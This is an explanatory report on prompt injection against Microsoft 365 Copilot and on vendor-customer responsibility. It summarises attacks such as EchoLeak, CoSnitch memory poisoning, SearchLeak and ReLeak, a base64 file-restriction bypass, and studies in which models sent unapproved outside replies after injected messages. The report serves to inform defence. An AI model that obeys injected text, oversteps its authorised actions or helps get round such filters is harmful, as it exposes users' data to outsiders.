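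The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts are independent. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. If the attacker sends 100 copies of one email and Microsoft's classifier catches the first, it will probably catch the rest, so the chance that at least one gets through may be closer to 1 per cent than to 63. If the attacker learns from each failure, each attempt is more likely to succeed than the last. The chance of success can also fall, for instance if the vendor notices the campaign and updates its filters.

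Measured success rates for repeated attacks are often lower than the formula gives. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported an attack success rate of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would have been about 38 and 99 per cent.

An average success rate can hide the difference between tasks that are nearly safe and tasks that are easy to attack. In the first coding test of Fable 5.1, 2.05 per cent of attempts succeeded with safeguards on. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have produced at least one break-in in about 39 of the 40 scenarios. Break-ins happened in only 18, some of which had several, and none occurred in the other 22. Lindhaven therefore cannot tell from the average which kind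 of task its purchasing work resembles.

Against the stronger attacker, the safeguards cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 56.87 to 12.80 per cent, but reduced the number of breached scenarios only from 38 to 36. They would seriously hinder an attacker who gets one try, but made almost no difference to one with 200.

If a classifier and a model each miss one injection in ten, together they miss one in a hundred only if their mistakes are unrelated. An email that reads like normal business correspondence is more likely to get past both, so the combined miss rate can be higher.

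### Whether a complete fix is possible

Attack success rates have fallen quickly. In July, The Decoder reported that no attack on Opus 5 had succeeded in 129 test scenarios, and suggested that the model might have solved prompt injection for browser agents. It also noted that OpenAI had said the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, likewise argues that organisations can reduce the risk but not remove it.

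Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian go further and give a reason why some attacks may be impossible to recognise. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy on which information flows are acceptable if they fit the norms of their setting. Those norms concern who sends the information, who receives it, on what authority, and what it contains. On this view, looking for instructions hidden in data misses much of the problem. If someone emails to request a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it, what matters is whether the approval is real.

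Suppose Lindhaven lets Copilot handle routine requests by itself, and a message arrives saying that the finance director has approved an early payment. The message might be true, but an attacker could send the same words. If Copilot cannot check, it has the same information in both cases and must act on the message with the same probability, q. It then obeys the attacker with probability q and refuses the honest supplier with probability 1 − q. The two error rates add up to one, so reducing either increases the other by the same amount.

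The proof depends on the two situations looking identical, and the researchers say it does not show that such a pair always exists. Copilot could tell the forgery from the genuine case if it could consult a reliable record of approvals or ask the finance director. But each check covers only some claims, and an attacker can invent others. The argument therefore shows that an agent acting alone on claims it cannot verify will make some mistakes of one kind or the other, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. It applies much less to EchoLeak, because Noor has no legitimate need for an image address with her contracts encoded in it, so Microsoft can block that outcome with almost no loss of useful function.

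Training a model to resist injections can also make it perform worse. The researchers compared Meta's open LLaMA model with SecAlign, a version of it trained this way. When the user had authorised only reading, the original replied to 54.0 per cent of the emails that claimed authority, and SecAlign replied to 88.2 per cent. SecAlign also warned the user about suspicious messages less often, flagging 54.6 per cent of a set of known injections, compared with 89.8 per cent for the original. The comparison covers only one model and one training method, but a vendor's statement that it has trained its model against injections does not by itself show that the model handles Noor's mail better.

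Clear limits from the user helped more. In another experiment, a colleague's message asked the assistant to do a task it could do and also to send an outsider a reply, which nobody had approved. GPT-5.4 sent the reply in 34 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user stated that outside communication needed sign-off, both rates fell to zero, and the rate for the older GPT-5.2 fell from 65 to 12 per cent.

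### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

If nobody can reliably recognise every injection, a designer can still restrict what happens after one succeeds. Kasneci and Kasneci propose letting the model suggest an action while software outside the model decides whether to allow it. Low-risk actions could run automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person to confirm them with the evidence in view, and high-risk ones would need a check through an independent channel. The system would refuse by default when the origin of an instruction is unclear.

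Information-flow control is a stricter version of the idea. Software labels each piece of text by origin, and whatever the model derives from that text inherits the label. Before any action, the software checks the label against a fixed rule. If Copilot had read a stranger's email while answering Noor, the rule could block it from contacting any outside server until she started a new conversation. The attacker's wording would no longer matter, because the rule does not depend on the model's judgement. Microsoft has developed such a system, FIDES, and helped write a set of design patterns with similar aims. It describes both as research towards its next generation of defences, so customers should not assume that Copilot already works this way.

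These designs make a copilot less useful. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that a system that stops outside content from influencing any action will also ignore genuine approvals. Noor may well want Copilot to read a supplier's question and send the answer, which a strict rule would block. A vendor could let her approve each exception, but then the protection again depends on how carefully she reads.

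Rules about Copilot's actions also don't make its answers true. If Copilot repeats forged bank details to Noor, Lindhaven still needs someone to ring the supplier before paying, using a number Lindhaven already has.

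## Which prompt injection reports vendors accept and fix

Researchers who get an injection past a copilot's defences usually report it to the vendor before publishing. The vendor then decides whether the flaw counts as a security vulnerability, how severe it is and whether the finder earns a reward. These decisions largely determine which weaknesses the vendor repairs, and customers have no part in them.

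### How Microsoft and GitHub sort reports

Microsoft rates prompt injections mainly by what the attacker gains. An injection is critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or carry out privileged actions as that user, without the user clicking anything. If the user has to click, the same theft is rated "important", one level lower. EchoLeak fits the critical level because the user only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question.

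Microsoft also lists injections that only let the attacker influence what the model writes. An answer with forged bank details could fall into this category, because it leaks no data and Copilot takes no action in Noor's name. Extracting the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model) does not count as a vulnerability.

The rewards follow the same order. In February and March 2026, Microsoft ran a bounty programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot that was open only to participants in a hacking event and paid only for critical and important flaws. Reports of ways to manipulate a model's response, the category that includes prompt injection, earned up to $8,000 for critical flaws and $4,000 for important ones. Reports of ways to inject ordinary program code could earn $30,000. A separate Microsoft bounty for AI products also pays up to $1,000 for moderate response-manipulation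 flaws.

The Copilot programme normally paid nothing for injections that affected only the attacker, leaks of the system prompt, or flaws in badly designed agents that users had built themselves. It also excluded types of flaw for which Microsoft was already investigating broad mitigations. This exclusion could be wide, because Microsoft did not name the types and is researching general defences against prompt injection.

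Microsoft may still fix a flaw that earns no reward, and it offers public credit to people whose unpaid reports lead to a fix. But people who look for flaws to earn money have less reason to look where there is no reward.

GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, sells a different Copilot, which helps programmers write software. GitHub doesn't pay for reports that only show that untrusted text can influence Copilot's output. The finder has to show a concrete effect, such as exposing another customer's data or making Copilot act without a confirmation that the product requires. GitHub applies the same test to its coding agent. It may reward an outsider who gets the agent to reach a secret or a network resource outside the project the agent is working on, but not one who only steers the agent within that project.

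If a user accepts a change that an attacker's text influenced, GitHub attributes the outcome to the user: "Copilot proposes; you decide." This is reasonable when a programmer can read and judge the proposed code, but less so when the harm is hard to see or the user cannot know that an attacker's text shaped the proposal.

### The dispute over John Russell's reports

In January 2026, the cybersecurity engineer John Russell objected publicly after Microsoft rejected four reports he had made about Copilot. According to TecnetOne, an IT company, he had used direct and indirect prompt injection to expose the system prompt. He had also bypassed Copilot's file-type restrictions by converting a forbidden file into base64 text, uploading the text and rebuilding the file inside the session, and had run commands in the isolated Linux machine that Copilot uses for code. According to HackingPassion, Microsoft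 closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

Russell's main argument was that Microsoft could not blame the general limitations of language models, because Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs that Copilot accepted. He thought Copilot checked its inputs badly.

Microsoft replied that he had not crossed any security boundary. The effects stayed within the user's own session, and he had not reached anyone else's data or gained extra rights.

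The comparison with Claude is good evidence that Microsoft could have blocked those particular inputs. It is weaker evidence about security in general, because a model that refuses a known trick may still fail against an attacker who adapts. It also does not rebut Microsoft's point that no other user was harmed. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, supports Microsoft's position on the system prompt. It holds that exposing a system prompt is not in itself a vulnerability, but that danger arises if the prompt contains sensitive data or the product relies on it to enforce security rules. OWASP adds that attackers can infer many of the rules anyway by watching how the model responds.

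Microsoft applied its published criteria consistently, but they test for immediate harm, and a finding classed as "not a vulnerability" can still help with a later attack. An attacker who knows the standing instructions can tailor an injection to them, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's automated attacker did. Running commands in the sandbox is harmless only while the isolation holds, and Cato's researchers broke that isolation later the same year. Nothing indicates that they used Russell's work.

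### From report to repair

Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Adir Gruss, a co-founder of the company that found the flaw, as saying this was "on the (very) high side". Microsoft tried a first fix in April 2025 but found further problems in May. Gruss partly blamed the flaw's novelty, because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

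Novelty cannot be the whole explanation, because a later flaw, CoSnitch, took longer. It affected the consumer version of Copilot, which people use with a personal Microsoft account. The United Nations University (UNU) notes that it did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. TechRadar reports that Varonis built a link that made Copilot run the attacker's prompt as soon as the victim clicked. The prompt could take whatever the victim had shared with Copilot in their sessions, as well as data from Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar if the victim had connected them. Varonis also found that when a victim asked Copilot to summarise a web page, the page could write an attacker's instructions into Copilot's permanent memory.

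Varonis had worked out the attack by asking Copilot about itself. Copilot explained each refusal, and the explanations gave the researchers ideas for the next attempt. Under Microsoft's criteria, those explanations alone would probably not have counted as a vulnerability, just as Russell's system prompt did not.

The table gives the repair times, including that of Reprompt, an earlier one-click attack on the consumer Copilot, whose dates come from The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* gives the exact day CoSnitch was fixed. Faisal says only that the three ReLeak reports were made within a period of about three weeks, so each of those repair times is a range. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*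 (2026) gives the same three fix dates.

| Flaw | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | By June 2025 | About 5 months |
| Reprompt (consumer) | August 2025 | January 2026 | About 5 months |
| CoSnitch (consumer) | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |
| SearchLeak | No date given | By 4 June 2026 | Unknown |
| ReLeak, sandbox chain | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 28 to 50 days |
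| ReLeak, file chain | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 83 to 105 days |
| ReLeak, image chain | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 87 to 109 days |

Microsoft fixed the ReLeak flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot faster than it fixed EchoLeak. This is encouraging, but there are too few cases to establish a trend, especially without a date for SearchLeak.

Customers normally hear nothing during these months. The researchers who found EchoLeak waited until Microsoft had fully fixed the flaw before publishing, because an early description would have helped attackers. But until then, Lindhaven would have gone on using Copilot as usual while Microsoft knew of a way to steal its data. Someone else may also find the flaw in the meantime. Microsoft's advisory on CoSnitch credits three people: one at Varonis, one at Microsoft and one with no stated employer. Others besides Varonis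 were evidently looking, though the three may have found different parts of the problem.

A server-side fix protects every customer as soon as it is ready, because no one has to install it. 三村 (2026), in *Microsoft、Azure・Copilotなど18件の脆弱性を修正*, reported that on 17 September Microsoft fixed 18 flaws in cloud services including Azure and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Seven had the maximum severity score of 10, and customers had no updates to install.

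### The disagreement over SearchLeak's severity

In June 2026, the press reported conflicting ratings for SearchLeak. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026), Varonis called the flaw critical. Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10 (medium) because the victim had to click, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high), assuming the victim did not have to do anything. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gave the same two scores.

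Part of this disagreement comes from comparing two different scales. Microsoft, like Varonis, labelled SearchLeak critical, and did so in the same record that contains the 6.5 score. The label is Microsoft's own judgement. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public formula based on a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account, whether the victim has to do anything, and how badly the flaw harms confidentiality. Changing only the answer about the victim's involvement raises SearchLeak's score from 6.5 to 7.5.

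Microsoft's answer to that question is better, because the attack could not start until the victim clicked the link. The database's entry may not have differed from Microsoft's record. The Next Web found the same answers and the same 6.5 score in both, though the entry may have changed between the reports.

The "critical" label for SearchLeak is harder to explain than its score, because Microsoft's published criteria rate a theft that needs a click as "important". Microsoft used that lower label for another Copilot flaw that required user interaction, listed in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), even though that flaw scored 7.1, higher than SearchLeak. CoSnitch also needed a click, but Microsoft labelled it critical, with a score of 8.8. Microsoft describes its criteria as guidelines and says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. This may explain the SearchLeak label, since the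 attacker needed only a link to a genuine Microsoft page. But this discretion means customers cannot reliably tell from the label whether an attack needed a click.

Severity ratings help administrators decide which update to install first when their company runs the software itself. Lindhaven had no SearchLeak update to install, so the rating would mainly have helped it decide how hard to look for signs of an earlier attack. A CVSS base score is a poor guide for that decision because it doesn't reflect what Noor's mailbox contained.

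### What "no customer action required" leaves out

In its advisory on SearchLeak, Microsoft wrote, "There is no action for users of this service to take." It made a similar statement about EchoLeak. This means that Microsoft has changed its own servers, the reported attack should no longer work, and no one at Lindhaven has to install or configure anything to get the fix.

Fixing a vulnerability does not necessarily undo what an attacker has already done through it. In its CoSnitch advisory, Microsoft likewise told users that they didn't need to do anything. But if an attacker had already planted instructions in someone's Copilot memory, those instructions would have survived a change of password or device. UNU writes that the only reliable remedy is for users to review and reset the memory themselves, which most never do. Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Copilot revealed its own flaw, one link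 read your inbox* (2026) explains that the account button on the consumer Copilot site leads to a list of stored memories, which users can delete individually or all at once.

Lindhaven also cannot learn from such a statement whether anyone took its data. Microsoft answered "No" to whether SearchLeak had been exploited, but that answer applies to SearchLeak in general and did not come from an investigation of Lindhaven's tenant. Microsoft would give the same answer if it had failed to detect an attack.

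A company that wanted to check for itself would need to know which period to examine. Microsoft's SearchLeak record does not say when the flaw first appeared, when Varonis reported it or when it was fixed. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* places the fix in early June, which gives an approximate end to the period but no start. Lindhaven would have to search back from June as far as its audit logs go. Less information was available about ReLeak at first. When Faisal wrote about the attacks on 5 December, two of the three entries in the public catalogue of flaws were still reserved, without full records.

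Customers also cannot inspect the repair. TechRadar could only speculate that Microsoft might have fixed CoSnitch by telling Copilot to stop explaining its guardrails. A detailed description could help attackers find a variant, so secrecy has some value. But customers then have to take the vendor's word that the repair is complete, and the April attempt to fix EchoLeak was incomplete. The vendor's assurance also covers only the reported attack. After Microsoft had declared SearchLeak fully mitigated, Cato's researchers again got data out through Bing.

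Microsoft provides the information in the CoSnitch advisory "as is" and without warranty, under a standard disclaimer. If Microsoft found that someone had taken Lindhaven's data, any duty to tell Lindhaven would come from the contract or from law.

### Behaviour that stays with the customer

If a vendor does not consider a behaviour a vulnerability, customers should not expect a fix or an advisory, and they have to plan for the behaviour themselves.

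Misleading answers are probably the most common example. An injected line in a supplier's offer could make Copilot leave a price increase out of its summary, or recommend that supplier over a cheaper one. GitHub would not pay for a report of that kind, and Microsoft's Copilot bounty excluded answers that were merely inaccurate. Noor would find it hard to tell whether an attacker was involved, because language models also leave things out of summaries when there is no attack. In either case, the protection is to check the original document before spending money based on the answer.

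When a customer writes an agent's system prompt, the customer has to deal with any leaks. Suppose Lindhaven builds a purchasing agent and puts the highest price it will pay for bearings in the agent's instructions. If a supplier gets the agent to reveal that price, Lindhaven loses its bargaining position. If Lindhaven reported the leak, Microsoft could answer that extracting a system prompt is not a vulnerability and that it does not pay for flaws in badly designed agents. Lindhaven should therefore assume that outsiders can read the instructions, and keep prices, passwords and access rules out of them.

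The customer is also responsible for what its staff approve. Suppose an injected email leads Copilot Cowork to draft a message with a confidential drawing attached, and Noor approves it. Because Cowork asked her first, Microsoft can reasonably say that the security control worked, even if Noor was approving her thirtieth draft of the day and did not open the attachment. If Cowork had sent the message without asking, Lindhaven could have reported a failed security control.

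## How published responsibility models divide the work

Microsoft's criteria for accepting reports determine only which flaws Microsoft will treat as its own. For the rest of the security work, a buyer can consult a shared responsibility model, which is a published document that assigns tasks to the vendor, the customer or both. Cloud companies have long used such models for storage and servers, and several organisations have now written versions for AI. These divide responsibility fairly clearly for passwords and staff training, but much less clearly for prompt injection through an email.

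### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft divides an AI product into three layers. The platform layer contains the model and the infrastructure that runs it. The application layer is the software around the model. This software takes the user's prompt, adds material from other sources and connects to plugins (add-ons that give a copilot extra abilities). The usage layer covers the product's users and their accounts, devices and data.

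Whoever builds or runs a layer of the system generally has to secure it, so the division of work depends on what the customer buys. A company that runs its own model on rented servers does almost everything. A company that builds an assistant on Microsoft's AI services gets the platform ready-made but has to design and protect the application. Lindhaven bought a finished product, or software as a service (SaaS), so Microsoft runs both the platform and the application. Microsoft accepts "operational responsibility for the full application stack" of products such as Copilot, including the safety systems, in its *Artificial Intelligence overview*.

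Microsoft does not mention prompt injection by name in its description of the layers. At the platform layer, it calls for a safety system that filters harmful instructions sent to the model, such as jailbreaks. At the application layer, it calls for a safety system that inspects the content added to the prompt and the exchanges with plugins and connectors. An injected email reaches the model as added content, so the application layer is the closer fit. The distinction hardly matters for Lindhaven, because Microsoft runs both layers and has the task of catching the injection in either case.

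At the usage layer, Microsoft tells customers to teach staff about AI-based attacks that use convincing fake text, voices or videos. That training would help Noor if someone sent her a forged message, but it would not have helped against EchoLeak, which manipulated the model rather than a person.

The division of responsibility can also change after the purchase. Microsoft notes that a provider may offer some of its security controls to the customer as settings. For example, if Microsoft adds a setting that keeps outside email away from Copilot, Lindhaven then has to decide whether to use it. If Lindhaven leaves the setting off and suffers an attack, Microsoft could point out that protection was available.

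### What Microsoft means by "shared"

Microsoft gives more detail in a planning guide to Microsoft 365 Copilot for Australian public bodies. The guide is for agencies with sensitive data, but it applies Microsoft's general AI responsibility model to the product Lindhaven uses. It divides some tasks differently from the overview.

| Task | Microsoft's Australian guide | Microsoft's AI overview, for finished products |
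|---|---|---|
| Staff training | Customer | Customer |
| Usage policy and admin controls | Customer | Customer |
| Identity, device and access management | Shared | Customer |
| Data governance | Shared | Customer |
| Plugins and data connections | Shared, but the customer answers for any that are custom-made or not from Microsoft | Microsoft handles "plugin governance" |
| Agents | Shared | Not assigned |

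In the guide, "shared" means that the customer decides on policies and configures the service, while Microsoft keeps the platform sound and enforces the customer's settings. For example, Lindhaven decides that only the purchasing team may open the contracts folder, and Microsoft ensures that Copilot applies that restriction. The two documents therefore differ less on identity and data than they appear to in the table, because the customer makes the decisions in both.

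The disagreement over plugins is more serious. Suppose Lindhaven connects Copilot to a parts database from another company, and an injection arrives through it. Under the guide, Lindhaven is responsible for the connector. But Microsoft wrote the model's standing instructions and built the filter that failed to recognise the injection. The guide does not explain how responsibility for the connector relates to responsibility for the filter.

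This definition of sharing works well for permissions, because each side knows what it has to do and can be held to it, but it fits prompt injection poorly. EchoLeak broke no permission, and a similar attack can succeed even when the customer has chosen sensible settings and Microsoft has enforced them all. Resisting injections may be part of keeping the platform sound, but the guide does not specify whether it is.

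Microsoft also assumes in the guide that a person stays in control, with Copilot drafting content but not selecting Send or Save without the user's explicit instruction. In the ReLeak file chain, however, an attacker's email made Copilot save a file after the user had asked an ordinary question. The guide reasonably makes the customer responsible for the consequences of human decisions, but it does not assign responsibility for a decision that an outsider makes through the model.

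### The Coalition for Secure AI's five layers

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards organisation OASIS, approved a more detailed model in May 2026. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Its central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, even if others do most of the work. CoSAI wants to prevent the usual dispute after an incident, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud company blames the customer, and the application's developers blame the model.

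CoSAI illustrates the rule with a prompt injection. An attack gets past the guardrails of a customer-facing chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. CoSAI divides accountability among four parties:

- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping tenants separate, that limit how far the damage spreads.
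- The application developer answers for guardrails, for checking inputs, and for access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, defining what the chatbot may access, and having a plan for incidents.

One attack can have four accountable parties without breaking the rule, because each is accountable for a different component. Investigators can then ask which controls failed and who has to repair them, which is more productive than asking who was at fault. The framework is less helpful when several controls fail together. If the model obeyed the injection, the guardrail missed it and nobody had classified the data, three parties have work to do, but CoSAI's framework offers no way to divide the loss among them and leaves liability to contracts and law.

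For Lindhaven, OpenAI is the model provider by default, Microsoft is both platform provider and application developer, and Lindhaven is the deploying organisation. The chatbot example applies only in part. A public chatbot usually does not need to read personal data, so the developer can keep that data out, which should have protected the chatbot in the example. Noor's copilot has to read her contracts to be useful. Lindhaven therefore cannot use this safeguard for much of its data, and depends more on Microsoft's filters and on blocking the routes by which data can leave.

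In an appendix, CoSAI lists the kinds of text that reach a model and names who is responsible for the state of each. The table applies CoSAI's assignments for finished products to Lindhaven.

| Text reaching the model | Who answers for it in a finished product | At Lindhaven |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Customer | Noor's question |
| System prompt | Application developer | Microsoft's standing instructions |
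| Retrieved documents | Application developer | A supplier's email that Copilot fetches |
| Prompts for planning, using tools and coordinating steps | Application developer | Copilot Cowork working out how to schedule a meeting |
| Built-in safety prompts | Model provider | OpenAI's own guardrails |

Under CoSAI's entry for retrieved documents, which applies to indirect prompt injection, Microsoft is responsible for a stranger's email once Copilot fetches it. The responsibility would be shared if Lindhaven had built its own assistant on a cloud platform, and Lindhaven's alone if it had run everything on rented servers. In a finished copilot, Microsoft decides how the software searches the mailbox, marks outside text and checks it, although it cannot control what strangers write.

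The table's entry for user input is hard to apply to SearchLeak, where the attacker's instructions were in a link and Copilot's search page treated them as the user's query. Read literally, the table makes Lindhaven responsible for text that Noor did not write and may never have seen. Elsewhere, CoSAI makes the application developer responsible for validating inputs, and CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* describes that duty as separate from those of the platform and the model provider. Holding the developer responsible is more sensible here, since only Microsoft could stop its search page from accepting a prompt from a link.

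A similar conflict arises over how independently a copilot acts. CoSAI grades AI systems from L0, which only provide information, to L5, which make decisions by themselves across different fields. At the two lowest levels, the user or organisation keeps primary accountability for everything the system does, because a person starts or approves each operation. CoSAI's example of L0 is search and question answering, which is what an employee was doing when the EchoLeak attack occurred. The theft would therefore be the customer's responsibility under the autonomy levels, but Microsoft's under the table of texts. The table is the better guide here, because the L0 rule assumes that a person starts or approves each operation, and no employee started or approved the theft.

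CoSAI also has a summary matrix that marks the information, application and platform layers of a finished product as "Shared" in the customer's row and "Provider-managed" in the provider's. CoSAI uses "Shared" to mean that both sides have obligations, and "Provider-managed" to mean that the provider owns and operates the layer while the customer inherits its controls. A buyer who read only the matrix could easily conclude that Lindhaven has to help run Copilot's injection filter, though Lindhaven has no means of doing so. A separate breakdown is more useful because it assigns application design, safety systems, plugins and content filtering to the provider, and data classification, business rules and configuration to the customer.

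### A car, a dealer and a driver

Buyers cannot directly compare vendors' responsibility models. CoSAI noted in May that Amazon's cloud business had published no AI responsibility model. It cites earlier three-layer models, including Microsoft's and a 2023 proposal from the Cloud Security Alliance, and objects that such models do not cover agents' boundaries or the governance of training data.

ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern IT, published a model that divides the work by company instead of by layer. The model provider is like a car manufacturer, the company that sells a product built on the model is like a dealer or rental firm, and the customer is like the driver. The provider makes the core parts safe and tests them. The seller secures its own application, filters content, keeps logs and passes the provider's conditions on to the customer. The customer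 controls what goes into the system, checks what comes out and takes responsibility for using it.

ISACA's article does not mention prompt injection either. The manufacturer's guardrails and the dealer's content filtering both seem relevant, but the article does not rank them. Microsoft is the dealer for Microsoft 365 Copilot, and also the manufacturer where it uses its own models.

The comparison is least convincing for the driver. ISACA holds the driver responsible for an accident, as the law often does, because the driver steers. In an indirect injection, an outsider is steering. Noor controls what she types, but a copilot's input also includes every message the software fetches for her. Checking the output is reasonable advice for a summary with a wrong price in it, but it comes too late when displaying the answer sends the data away.

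### Whether responsibility should follow control

All these models assume, in some form, that a party should answer for what it controls. For prompt injection, this supports giving the vendor a large share of the responsibility, because only Microsoft can choose Copilot's models, retrain its classifiers, or stop Bing and Teams from passing data to an outside server.

The customer is also responsible for part of the work under the same idea. Microsoft stores Lindhaven's files but has no way of knowing that a folder called "Spring" contains a plan to buy a competitor, or that half the staff can open it only because someone set the permissions hastily in 2019. Lindhaven knows this or can find out. It also decides whether Noor needs a copilot and whether a copilot should have access to the managing director's mailbox.

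The two contributions mostly affect different quantities. If an attack succeeds with probability p and then costs Lindhaven an amount L, the expected loss per attack is

p × L.

Microsoft's filters and blocked exfiltration routes mainly reduce p, while Lindhaven's permissions mainly reduce L by limiting what an attacker can find. Halving either one halves the expected loss, so neither side's part is secondary. But a customer can also reduce p by excluding outside email, and Microsoft can reduce L for everyone by choosing cautious default settings.

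Where either side could do the job, there is a good argument for giving it to the vendor, because one server-side fix covers every customer. Otherwise, thousands of companies would each have to find, understand and change a setting, and many would never do it. This argument does not apply to the folder called "Spring", because Microsoft would have to learn every customer's business to do that work well.

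### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should address 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only risks in areas where they had declared expertise, and 106 had declared it in privacy and 103 in AI security vulnerabilities.

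The experts rated seven kinds of actor on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). They judged responsibility by whether the actor ought to take the lead, whether it has the skills and resources, and how much it contributes to the harm. Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most. People affected by AI, whether or not they use it, scored 2 or 3 for most risks, although the experts considered them and users the most vulnerable. The experts rated deployers moderately to highly responsible for many risks.

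The study's categories do not match the two sides of a copilot contract, so its ratings favour Lindhaven only at first sight. The highest-rated companies are those that create general-purpose models, which for Copilot usually means OpenAI. A "deployer" in the study is any organisation that puts AI into something it uses internally or into a product it delivers to others. Lindhaven fits the first half of that definition and Microsoft the second, so a high rating for deployers cannot show which of the two should do more.

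In the written comments on privacy and security, one expert argued that the deployer is primarily responsible for privacy because it chooses the model supplier, designs the flow of data, sets access rights and retention periods, and trains the users. The expert wrote that responsibility "should track control over exposure" and the relationship with the people whose data is at stake. With a finished copilot, Microsoft chooses the model supplier and designs the flow of data, while Lindhaven sets access rights and trains the users. The expert's reasoning therefore divides responsibility between Microsoft and Lindhaven in this case, although it was meant to place it on one actor.

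Another expert, commenting on security, called it "wrong-headed" to make model developers responsible, because the vulnerability lies in the whole system and nobody expects a system to secure itself. But the expert added that a developer offering its model as a service is also a deployer. A third expert thought that only safeguards outside the model can help, and that these are prone to error. Each comment is one person's reasoning, although Saeri and colleagues selected the published comments partly because they reflected patterns among several experts.

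The study is good evidence that specialists do not want to leave AI risks to users, but weak evidence about any particular contract. Its panel was unrepresentative, with 79 per cent from Europe or North America and only nine members who said they worked for a frontier AI company. The researchers also point out that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, such as how to divide blame between distant and nearby causes, so more data would not resolve it.

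### The objection that sharing passes on the cost

Critics of shared responsibility can argue that it lets vendors sell a product with a known design weakness and leave customers to manage it. Lindhaven pays Microsoft a licence fee and still has to label files, tidy up old permissions, train its staff and have Noor read every draft before she approves it. It does part of this work because of a weakness in language models that it did not create and cannot repair.

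Some evidence suggests that vendors draw the boundary to suit themselves. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) reports that AI vendors "almost universally" declined responsibility for flaws that researchers reported to them. The vendors accepted responsibility for the security of the model, but considered prompt injection, user error and browser weaknesses out of scope. A written shared responsibility model would at least make such refusals easier to challenge, provided that the vendor did not write it alone.

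Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which many actors share a responsibility but none takes it on. They also describe the opposite possibility, defence in depth, in which each actor adds a safeguard and an attacker has to defeat them all. They conclude that other actors' safeguards should supplement, not replace, those of developers and governments.

The reply to the critics is that no vendor knows how to remove the weakness, so somebody has to limit the damage, and only the customer can do some of that work. Lindhaven would need sensible file permissions even without a copilot, to guard against stolen passwords and curious colleagues. Microsoft accepted the reports of EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak and repaired the flaws at its own expense. The "out of scope" complaint fits Microsoft's treatment of misleading answers and exposed system prompts better than its treatment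 of data theft.

This is a good reason to give customers some of the tasks, but not to make them bear the loss when they have done those tasks and the vendor's part fails. Microsoft decides when a feature is safe enough to release and whether it is on by default, and earns money from those decisions. Lindhaven also chose to buy, but with far less information about what could go wrong.

The label "shared" would be fairer if it depended on whether a party can operate a control and check that it works. Lindhaven can look up who has access to the contracts folder and correct the list, so it can reasonably take responsibility for that access. It cannot test whether Copilot's filter recognises a link in an unusual notation before an attacker tries one, and calling such a filter shared would only obscure who has to fix it. Noor's approval of drafts falls between these cases because she can refuse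 to send a message but depends on Microsoft to show clearly what is being sent and to whom.

None of these models makes anyone liable for failing to meet their responsibilities. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the expert study, compares AI with aviation and medicines, where the public is also the most exposed and manufacturers and regulators carry most of the responsibility. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability put pressure on the responsible parties in those industries, but the equivalents for AI are "nascent or absent". CoSAI advises organisations to write the division of responsibilities, and the remedies for failure, into their contracts with vendors. Microsoft might discuss such terms with a bank that has 50,000 licences, but a pump maker with 180 employees will probably have to accept the standard contract.

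## Agents and connectors that the customer adds

Microsoft's planning guide lists agents as a "shared" responsibility, but the customer's share of the work grows with each part it builds. If Lindhaven builds its own agent to handle customers' emails, it takes over many decisions that Microsoft makes for the finished copilot. Lindhaven then chooses who can send the agent text, whose access rights the agent uses, which tools it can call, whether a person approves its actions, and where its output can go. Lindhaven may also become a "provider" under EU law.

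Building an agent takes little skill. *A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how someone using Copilot Studio, Microsoft's no-code platform for making agents, writes some instructions in plain English and presses a few buttons. Lindhaven's service manager could connect an agent to the customer database without anyone from IT looking at the result.

### The agent that emailed out customer records

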